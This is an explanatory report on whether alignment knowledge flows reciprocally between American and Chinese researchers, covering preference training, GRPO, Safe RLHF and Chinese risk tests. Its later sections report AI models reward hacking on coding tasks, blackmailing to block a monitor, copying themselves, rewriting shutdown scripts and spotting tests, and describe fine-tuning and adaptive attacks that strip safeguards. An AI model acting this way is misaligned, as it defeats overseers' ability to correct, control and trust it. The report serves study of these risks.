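# Reciprocity in the flow of alignment knowledge between American and Chinese researchers

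## What alignment knowledge is and how it crosses between the two countries

Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers tests for dangerous capabilities, robustness (whether a model still behaves well when given strange or hostile inputs) and risk management. Alignment knowledge is the findings, methods, data, tools and practical know-how that help someone align a model or check whether it is aligned. Researchers in the United States and China both produce it, and much of it is free to read. The two countries are also competing to build the most capable AI, which raises the question of who benefits from this free access.

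### Training a model on human preferences

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Asked how to treat a burn, it may reply with three more questions about burns, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better, so the method uses those comparisons to train the model.

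The developers have the language model write two answers to the same question, and a paid rater picks the better one. They repeat this many thousands of times. Next they train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Without the penalty, it tends to produce bad answers that score highly, such as long or flattering ones.

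Human preferences are a weak guide once a model becomes more capable than its raters, because a rater who cannot follow a proof cannot say which of two proofs is correct. Much current alignment research is about this problem. The method also works the same way whatever the raters prefer. If they reward refusals to help with a pathogen, the model learns to refuse, and if they reward silence about Taiwan, it learns to stay silent. Training a model to follow instructions well makes it both better behaved and a better product.

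### Findings, materials and know-how

The equation above is a published finding. It is free to copy, and the ideas around such findings spread quickly between the two countries. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published a long essay on AI risk in January 2026, a popular Chinese technology account posted a faithful summary the next day, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). But reading matters less than uptake, meaning that researchers or developers in the other country use the finding.

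Research materials include raters' recorded choices, training code, test questions and weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), all of which a team would otherwise have to build again. They travel as easily as papers when their owners release them, and they are easier to trace, since a team that runs somebody else's software usually names it. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, ran its 2025 risk tests on Inspect, a program from the British government's AI safety institute. American tools can reach Chinese teams the same way. Chinese scientists have released materials too, among them SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and study, are also research materials.

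Tacit know-how is harder to transfer. In preference training, it includes how to word instructions so that raters agree, how strong to make the penalty, and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Little of this is published, because companies guard some of it and the people who have it would struggle to write some of it down. People learn it by working together, so its spread depends on jobs, visas and joint projects. An example from outside alignment is the career of Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, recounts that Yao spent thirty years at leading American universities, returned to China in 2004, and set up a class at Tsinghua University whose graduates went on to found leading AI start-ups.

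Government restrictions probably fall hardest on this last kind of knowledge. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the boundary is unclear on a technical subject like AI. A cautious American researcher can still download BAAI's papers but may decline to work with the people who wrote them.

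### Who does the work

On the American side, companies matter most because they hold the strongest models and can run experiments on them that outsiders cannot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (based in London but American-owned) all publish safety research. Universities such as Berkeley and Stanford do much of the open academic work. Among the non-profits, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in 2023, which leading Chinese academics also signed. METR and Redwood Research, both in Berkeley, test what models can do and how to keep control of them.

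In China, universities have done more of the work. Sheehan found in 2024 that most Chinese technical work on the safety of advanced models came from groups at top universities, often building on Western academic research, and that Chinese companies published relatively little. Professors there also have more say in policy than company executives do. Tsinghua and Peking University are the main academic centres. Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, is among the most prolific producers of safety papers. The best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), all known abroad more for their open-weight models than for safety research.

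Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, works mostly as a go-between. Its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers Chinese research and policy for foreign readers. It also publishes a yearly survey of the Chinese field, runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models, and holds a forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Its staff also join international projects. Kwan Yee Ng, for example, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), alongside Jessica Newman of Berkeley and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a British testing group. Writing a report together is one of the few settings where people from both countries can pick up each other's unwritten judgement.

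### How China came to have a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The institutes test advanced models and study their risks. China attended and signed the summit's declaration but had no such institute. It now has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origin through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and gives most of the credit to a small circle of well-connected scientists and policy experts.

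Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. In 2023 several of them signed international warnings alongside Western colleagues, and the British and American AI safety institutes then gave them a model to adapt. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists spoke warmly of the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Communist Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a document that sets policy for five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be bidding to become the institute, and websites appeared that purported to belong to it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that when an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions but China was not among the ten members.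 The Chinese institute, CnAISDA, made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing bodies: Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research centres linked to the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues point out that this spared the government from choosing one over the others. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and in 2025 its website existed only in English. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and now has more than 100 staff. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has publicly championed CnAISDA, and an official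 of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it.

At least one analyst, in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, expected a new China-led world AI organisation to displace CnAISDA. CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of an American delegation. Yao presented Tsinghua's latest safety tests there, and two other speakers described work on AI safety benchmarks and on grading an organisation's safety capability, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). CnAISDA produces little knowledge itself, but it is useful to American researchers because it brings together the people who do.

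### One word for safety and security

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order and uses *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In English, safety is about harm in general, as in aircraft design, while security implies an adversary, as at an airport checkpoint. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes roughly this distinction. Chinese readers and translators have to work out the sense from context. The English version of CnAISDA's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, is inconsistent. It uses "safety technologies" for 安全技术 when calling for more investment, but "security research" when calling for countries to exchange research in 安全技术. Someone reading only the English would take these for two subjects.

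*Anquan* also covers political risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by the researcher Alex Colville, examines standards for generative AI that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. Their list of 31 risks opens with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. When Colville asked Zhipu and DeepSeek models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, they named none and praised the government's efforts instead, which meets the regulator's standard for *anquan*.

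Chinese mentions of AI *anquan* don't always refer to censorship, though. The party document of July 2024 lists it after food, drugs and biosecurity, in a passage about disasters and public emergencies, and deals with AI-generated content in another section. Sheehan concluded that the leadership meant large-scale dangers to the public in that passage. The meanings often appear together. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs a group whose vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and from the national body for responding to cyberattacks. At the group's first meeting, he asked it to anticipate risks from the most advanced models.

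The breadth of the term *anquan* makes comparison difficult. Searching Chinese papers for it returns work on hacking and political content as well as work on keeping control of powerful systems, so a count of papers depends heavily on who sorted them and how. Company statements are also ambiguous. A Chinese developer that reports thorough *anquan* testing may have checked whether its model can help build a weapon or whether its answers about Taiwan are politically acceptable, and readers can tell which only from the list of tests. The English distinction between "safety" and "security" is becoming less clear too, since Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

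### A shared interest or a one-way transfer

In late 2026, American companies have the strongest models. Chinese developers are some months behind but lead in open-weight models. American companies have begun to adopt these Chinese models, even as Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The two governments agreed in May to hold new discussions on AI safety, and in September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month.

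People who see safety as a shared interest argue that an accident with a powerful AI system would not stay in the country that caused it. Sheehan compares some safety technology to the devices that prevent accidental nuclear explosions, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because it wanted its enemy's weapons to be safe too. He added in 2024 that no equivalent device existed for AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more self-interested case from former American officials, who think safety talks let Washington see China's advances and weak points. The spread of Chinese open-weight models adds a practical reason to cooperate on safety, because flaws in models from Hangzhou or Beijing now affect software used in American offices.

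The opposing view is that the United States is giving useful knowledge to a rival and getting little back. Singer and colleagues describe American policymakers who fear that technical cooperation would inadvertently improve Chinese capabilities, and they note proposed laws to restrict joint research. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the American government has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and that China has replied that the United States wants a monopoly. That accusation concerns capabilities, and copying a company's model differs from reading a paper its researchers chose to publish. Still, preference training shows why the worry extends to safety research. The technique makes a model both safer and more useful, and it works as well for censorship as for other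 purposes.

The sides also disagree about how much the two countries share the same fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as his company does. Colville thinks the Chinese government puts political control first. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), while the American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity. A government that expects to keep control of AI may still want better tools for doing so, but it has less reason to give up something of its own to get them.

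## What would count as reciprocity

Whether the United States gets a fair return for its alignment research depends on what counts as a return. China could publish as many alignment papers as the United States, or it could publish a few that American developers use. It could also publish little but let its researchers write and talk as freely as American researchers do. Trade and arms control negotiators faced the same problem decades ago, and political scientists have developed terms for it.

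### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the standard account in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986). He set two conditions for calling an exchange reciprocal. It must be contingent, meaning that each side returns good for good and bad for bad. What each side gives must also be worth roughly as much as what it gets. The match can only be rough because governments have no common measure for comparing, say, a tariff cut with a promise of military restraint.

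In the abstract of his 1986 article in International Organization, Keohane distinguished two forms of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equivalent value, as when two countries each agree to scrap a hundred missiles. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a whole group, equivalence is looser, and people cooperate largely from a sense of obligation. For example, farmers may help with any neighbour's harvest, even though the neighbour they help may never help them in return. Cooperation is still conditional, but more weakly. Keohane explains in a note that it depends on the group continuing to function, whatever any single member does. Open science works largely this way, with researchers publishing their findings and using those of strangers without tracking what they owe each other.

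Both forms have weaknesses. Partners in a specific exchange have to agree on what things are worth, and each has a motive to overvalue its own concessions. The word itself can cause confusion, too. *A Role-Theoretic Approach to International Reciprocity* (Yazidi, 2021) recalls Keohane's observation that American supporters and opponents of freer trade both claimed reciprocity as their principle. Holding out for an equal return can also hurt the side that waits. Keohane cites Arthur Dunkel, then head of the world trade body GATT, who argued in 1984 that it made no economic sense for a country to answer foreign trade barriers by making its own economy less efficient. Keohane added that delay can still be politically prudent if it induces other countries to open their markets sooner. Diffuse reciprocity avoids this bargaining but allows some members to benefit without ever contributing.

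Lepgold and Shambaugh later argued in *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) that some exchanges fit neither form. These exchanges are lopsided in value or timing but still satisfy both sides. An American laboratory might be satisfied with ten Chinese papers for a hundred of its own if it mainly wants Chinese laboratories to keep publishing.

### Four measures of an equal exchange

People arguing about American and Chinese research tend to conflate four measures of equality: volume, uptake, benefit and permission. The two countries can be equal by one measure but not by another.

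Equal volume means that both countries publish the same amount of alignment research. Papers are easy to count in principle, but the Chinese total is uncertain because *anquan* is a broad term, and joint papers belong to neither country alone. Joint work is common in AI generally. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' largest foreign collaborator, though Americans working without foreign co-authors did a large majority of AI safety research.

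Equal uptake means that each country's researchers and developers use the other's work to the same extent. Uptake can be unequal even when both countries publish the same number of papers. If each publishes a hundred a year, for example, Chinese developers might apply methods from thirty of the American papers while American developers apply methods from three of the Chinese ones. Citations are the usual evidence of uptake, but researchers may cite a paper only as a courtesy, and a company can use a method without citing anyone.

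Equal benefit means that each country becomes safer by the same amount because of the other's work. Benefit can be equal even when volume is unequal. If China published ten papers to America's hundred, and one of the ten described an inexpensive way to catch models that behave well only during tests, the two countries might gain equally. Benefit can also be unequal when uptake is equal. If each country adopted one test from the other, the American test might expose a flaw that Chinese developers had missed, while the Chinese test only confirmed what American developers already knew about their models.

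Benefit is the hardest of the four to measure, because it requires estimating what each side would have done without the other's help. It also depends on where each side starts, since a developer with weak safeguards has more to gain from a good paper than one with strong safeguards. The same help can also benefit both sides, as when an American method makes a Chinese open-weight model safer for the American companies that run it.

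Equal permission means that both countries have the same rules on researchers publishing, talking to foreigners and travelling. Two countries with identical rules would still publish different amounts if one had ten times as many alignment researchers. They could also differ in how much they use each other's work, because most Chinese researchers read English and few American researchers read Chinese. Unequal rules could still benefit both countries equally. If Beijing silenced its companies but not its universities, a single university paper might help American developers as much as all the American papers helped Chinese ones.

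Researchers can be less free to share knowledge than the rules allow. For example, the American listing of BAAI discourages some contacts that it doesn't forbid. Employers can also limit sharing, since a company may keep a finding secret even when its government would let it publish.

All four measures concern equivalence, and none shows contingency. Suppose Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory would each publish their safety research whatever researchers in the other country did. Their contributions might match on every measure, but neither would be a response to the other. Evidence of reciprocity in Keohane's full sense would have to include a case where one side shared more, or less, because of what the other had done.

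### A Chinese algorithm in Western experiments

How reciprocal the exchange looks depends heavily on the measure, as the training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) illustrates. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to improve a model's mathematical ability with fewer computing resources. GRPO is a variant of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI published in 2017 and later used to train models on human preferences.

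PPO needs a critic, a second network usually about as large as the model itself. The critic predicts how well an answer will score, and training then encourages answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a grader scores them all, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

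If the model writes four answers to a sum, and the correct one scores 1 while the other three score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can change the model, and GRPO keeps the drift penalty from ordinary preference training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers need to hold two sets of model weights in memory instead of three, although they often have the model write many more answers to each question.

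DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training with GRPO aligned the model more closely with human preferences and also raised its benchmark scores.

American alignment researchers now use GRPO too. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a study from Redwood Research, used it to train Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. An honest solution would fail these tests, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. Models that learned these tricks also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where they could blackmail someone to keep a monitoring system from being switched on. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such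 cheating as acceptable, but the resulting models misbehaved more. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

A count of alignment papers would probably leave out *DeepSeekMath*, whose subject is mathematics. Yet GRPO, the method it introduced, is a clear case of American researchers using Chinese work. Its benefit to safety is harder to judge. Jose and Stastny could presumably have run their experiment with PPO at greater expense, so GRPO mainly saved them money, as it does for anyone building a more capable model. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss GRPO for that reason while crediting the United States with preference training, which also made models more useful. GRPO should count as a Chinese method that helps American alignment research, but it is poor evidence that Chinese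 developers share what they learn about alignment itself.

Chinese models raise a similar problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to study reward hacking and compare ways of stopping it. Alibaba supplied the model but may also be among the first to benefit from the findings, since they concern its own product.

### Replications, untranslated papers and simultaneous findings

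Replication, or repeating someone else's experiment, adds knowledge even when it looks like copying, as the work on cheating models shows. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that the bad behaviour did not spread if the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama, but they also note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the same remedy in the models it tested. A developer who had read only the original might have relied on the remedy too much.

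If a Chinese team repeated Anthropic's experiment on a Chinese model, its paper would add to China's volume of research and count as Chinese uptake of an American finding. It would count as American uptake only once someone in the United States acted on the result. Anthropic might gain more from a failed replication than from a successful one, because the failure would reveal a limit that Anthropic had not found in its own tests. A database that records only the Chinese paper's citation of Anthropic would show knowledge flowing to China but not any American use of the result.

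A safety paper published only in Chinese counts towards volume and shows that its authors had permission to publish, but it may have no readers in the United States. AI translation has made such a paper easy to read, so the larger obstacle is finding it, which Concordia AI's newsletter makes easier. Until someone abroad uses the paper, it counts as available knowledge but not as uptake. Closing that gap mostly takes effort from American readers, whereas Chinese researchers made their effort when they learned English.

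Two teams may also make the same discovery independently. Suppose researchers in Berkeley and Beijing find the same flaw in a training method and publish before either hears of the other's work. Each country learns almost nothing from the other except that a second team got the same result. If one team later cites the other, the citation will look like uptake even though the team had already found the flaw itself. Conversely, a team that read a foreign paper and did not cite it can appear to have made the discovery alone. Independent discovery also limits what secrecy could achieve. If the Berkeley team had withheld its paper, Chinese developers would still have learned of the flaw from the Beijing team.

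### Why publication differs from barter

Publishing papers is not an ordinary swap between two countries, though complaints about an unequal exchange often treat it as one. In an ordinary swap, as Lewinsohn describes it in *Paid on Both Sides*, each party agrees to do its part to get the other to do the same, is willing only if the other is, and regards the other as bound by the deal. Publication has none of these features. Anthropic does not post a paper on condition that Tsinghua posts one in return, and Tsinghua breaks no agreement if it posts nothing.

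A publicly released paper is what economists call a public good. Its author cannot show it to Stanford and hide it from Tsinghua, and one reader's use leaves no less for others. To keep a finding from China, an American laboratory would have to keep it from British, Canadian and most American researchers too, or share it privately with a few people it trusted. The author also cannot tell what a rival has used, because a company in either country can train its next model with a method from the other and never mention it.

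Bartering unpublished findings would be difficult because neither laboratory could judge what the other's finding was worth without seeing it, and once it had seen the finding, it would have little reason to give its own in return.

Publication is closer to a gift, which *Gift-giving and reciprocity in global society* (Heins, Unrau and Avram, 2018) defines as a generous transfer with no guarantee of a return. But gifts usually have a known recipient, who may feel indebted. The paper describes the anthropologist Wilton Dillon's study of French reactions to the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. Dillon found that many French people resented the aid because they felt obliged to repay it and could not. A Chinese researcher who downloads an American paper is under much less pressure, because the paper was meant for anyone and scientific custom requires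 only a citation. Any return may also be indirect. A Chinese team may learn from an American paper and publish a test, which a British team improves and an American company adopts. A tally of direct exchanges between China and the United States would miss this diffuse reciprocity.

These features also make it hard to enforce an equal exchange by retaliation. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. Each entry was a strategy for a repeated game in which either player could gain by exploiting the other, but both did worse if both tried it. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, beat 14 other strategies to win the first tournament. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entrants, who had seen the first results.

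Tit-for-tat depends on seeing the other player's last move. Governments can see changes in each other's rules and roughly count papers, but they cannot see most of the alignment knowledge that companies use, let alone how much safer it made them. Retaliation against unequal uptake would therefore rest on guesswork, and a wrong guess could set off a run of reprisals. A more forgiving strategy may not solve this. One that retaliates only after two offences in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in the second.

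The game may also be the wrong model. In it, a player does better by withholding, no matter what the other player does. If an American laboratory benefits from safer Chinese models, it may prefer to publish even when it gets nothing in return.

### Which measure suits which decision

The number of papers mainly measures effort. If the papers have been sorted by subject, the count can help a foundation judge whether China is training more alignment researchers. It provides little evidence of whether Americans have received anything useful.

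A laboratory or funder that wants to learn more from Chinese research should find out why American researchers use little of it. If Americans are missing good papers, translation and better indexes would help. If they have read the papers and found little they can use, the money would be better spent on joint experiments or on studying Chinese models.

Continued publication by American laboratories makes sense for the United States if it leaves Americans safer than secrecy would, after allowing for any help it gives a rival's capabilities. The two countries need not benefit equally. Equality matters in its own right only to someone who would give up an American gain to prevent a larger Chinese one.

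Permission is the natural measure of reciprocity for visas, conferences and restrictions such as the one on BAAI. Governments control these rules directly and can change them together, so the rules suit specific reciprocity better than papers do. So does material that each side can withhold until the other delivers, such as incident reports or the details of a testing method. Washington and Beijing have already set up a channel for reporting incidents, and they could make its use conditional on reciprocity without affecting open publication.

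Two countries can bargain this way and still share the results with others. Keohane thought trade institutions had found ways to combine some advantages of specific and diffuse reciprocity. GATT members typically bargained over tariffs in pairs or small groups and then extended each cut to the whole membership. Under a similar agreement on safety testing, the two governments could negotiate what each would hand over and then publish whatever was safe to release.

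## What Chinese researchers have contributed to alignment

Chinese researchers publish far more on the safety of advanced AI than they did in 2024. Concordia AI, the go-between organisation in Beijing, keeps the most useful count. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), its May report, counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months. Its July 2026 report counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

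These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a six-month average and the other two are single months. Monthly totals fluctuate because researchers post papers in batches around conference deadlines. A quiet June or a busy April could explain part of the rise between the two later counts, but could hardly explain a near-quadrupling since early 2024. AI publishing has also grown everywhere, so the counts don't show whether safety makes up a larger share of Chinese AI research than before.

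Concordia counts papers on "frontier" safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced models. Its 2024 examples included work on making a model forget dangerous material, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. This category is much narrower than the results of a search for *anquan*, but Concordia's analysts still have to decide which papers qualify. If they began to include more work on AI agents, for instance, the total would rise even if researchers were doing the same work as before.

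Concordia's list of key research groups also grew, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026, and 20 of the 28 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten, so an American who followed only its work would miss most of the field.

### A safety limit for preference training

Safe RLHF is probably the best-known Chinese contribution to alignment. Josef Dai, Yaodong Yang and colleagues at Peking University introduced this form of preference training in October 2023. Ordinary preference training gives each answer a single score for both its helpfulness and its potential harm, which often conflict. A rater who must choose between clear instructions for making a poison and a polite refusal has to decide how much helpfulness should count against harm, and another rater may decide differently.

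The Peking University team asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a scoring model on each set of judgements. One model gives a reward, R, for helpfulness. The other gives a cost, C, which is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The goal of training is then:

maximise the average R, subject to average C ≤ d

Here d is a limit that the developers choose. The usual training algorithms can't enforce a limit directly, so the method uses a penalty for harm instead. Each answer scores R − λC, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. λ rises when the average cost C is above the limit, which increases the penalty, and falls when the average is below it, so that training can concentrate on helpfulness again.

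Suppose the model can give a full answer with a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, or a cautious one with a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. With λ, the weight on cost, at 0.1, the full answer scores 3.8 and the cautious one 3.1, so training favours the full answer. If the average cost stays too high, λ keeps rising. At 0.5, the full answer scores 3 and the cautious one 3.5, so training favours the cautious answer. Developers who set the weight by hand would have to guess it in advance and start again if they guessed badly.

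The team ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA. On the team's own test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent, and raters also found the answers more helpful. The researchers released their code, models and rating data, so other teams didn't have to collect new ratings.

The Peking University team drew mostly on American work. Anthropic had collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, and OpenAI researchers had used Lagrange multipliers in 2019 to keep simulated robots within safety limits while they learned. The team advanced this work by combining the two techniques in a working method for language models.

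In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a weakness in limiting the average cost. Nine needlessly timid answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one dangerous answer with a cost of 9, and the average still meets a limit of zero. They proposed penalising each violation separately. A team at the University of Pennsylvania worked out how to calculate a suitable λ before training, so that it doesn't need constant adjustment.

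*IR³* (2026) uses a similar multiplier to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty grows when signs of hacking exceed a ceiling and shrinks when they fall below it. Lagrange multipliers are standard mathematics, so the resemblance is not evidence that one team learned from the other.

### Why later training undoes alignment

A model's alignment can be very easy to remove. In 2023, researchers from Princeton and other American institutions removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Jiaming Ji, Yaodong Yang and colleagues at Peking University offered a general explanation, which they called elasticity.

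Their argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes less space to record, so compression measures how well a model fits each body of text it has learned from. The first round of training covers trillions of words, while alignment training covers very few by comparison. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers derived that when further training disturbs a model, its fit to the smaller body of text worsens much faster than its fit to the larger one, roughly in proportion to the difference in size. They compared the two bodies of text to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more when both are pulled.

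To test this, the researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They found it easier to train later copies to write like earlier ones than the reverse. In a second experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to risky questions, and then on bad examples. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better before training on the bad ones, but at first deteriorated faster during it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more initial training.

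If that last pattern continued in the most advanced models, developers would find it harder to keep them aligned with a small amount of training at the end. But the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for models many times that size. The word "resist" in the title describes a statistical tendency and doesn't imply intent.

A team from Princeton and Google DeepMind published a different explanation in the same month. It found that alignment mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so if an attacker tricks a model into starting to comply, the model will often continue. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. The American team trained models to recover after a bad start, whereas elasticity suggests that alignment needs more data or should begin earlier in training. The Association for Computational Linguistics,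 the main scholarly society in the field, gave the Peking University paper one of its best-paper awards in 2025.

### Red lines and risk tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI worked on the more practical problem of how a developer should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its release or development. The framework borrows from the safety policies that Western companies had adopted since Anthropic published the first in 2023.

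The laboratory also published tests of recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation. The laboratory largely adapted its thresholds from Western practice, but the test results were new. They also measured models from several developers on a common scale, which a company's report on its own model rarely does.

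Results of this kind depend heavily on the set-up. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models software tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in half the trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine out of ten, and the researchers announced that AI had crossed a red line. However, the models ran on a machine that already held their weights, and nobody tried to stop them. A model escaping in the real world would also have to find computers to run on and avoid detection.

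Concordia AI's newer *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found much less ability of this kind. It reports that DeepSeek's model had only a limited capacity to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas Concordia tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

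The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. When Concordia tested it without extra guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. Concordia warns that the model often recognised that it was being tested, so these percentages may not match its behaviour in real use. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

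DeepSeek commissioned this assessment and agreed on the fee in advance, but it did not review the findings and had no veto. Concordia tested the model only by sending it questions and reading its answers, so it could not see the model's internal workings.

### Coding agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made reward hacking a more serious problem. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Rogero (2026) found that models cheat in more sophisticated ways as they become more capable, and that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit. Chinese developers have begun to publish detailed accounts of how they deal with reward hacking.

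*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a common form of cheating in training. An agent receives a bug report and a copy of a program, and earns a reward if its repair passes a set of tests. Many of these bugs come from real projects whose programmers fixed them long ago. Some agents found the published fix and used it to build their own repair, so passing the tests did not show that they could find the fault themselves. Xiaomi's engineers turned such incidents into training examples meant to discourage cheating. They also removed leaked solutions from the training environment, screened it for other shortcuts and audited the agents' work throughout training.

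*IQuest-Q1* (2026), from a laboratory backed by the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, describes the environment in more detail. The laboratory's engineers cleaned each program's change history, which might contain the real fix, and restricted access to the internet and to sensitive files. When an agent tried something forbidden, the system blocked the action, told the agent it had done so, and let it continue honestly. The engineers excluded confirmed cases of cheating from the training data and used them to write new blocking rules.

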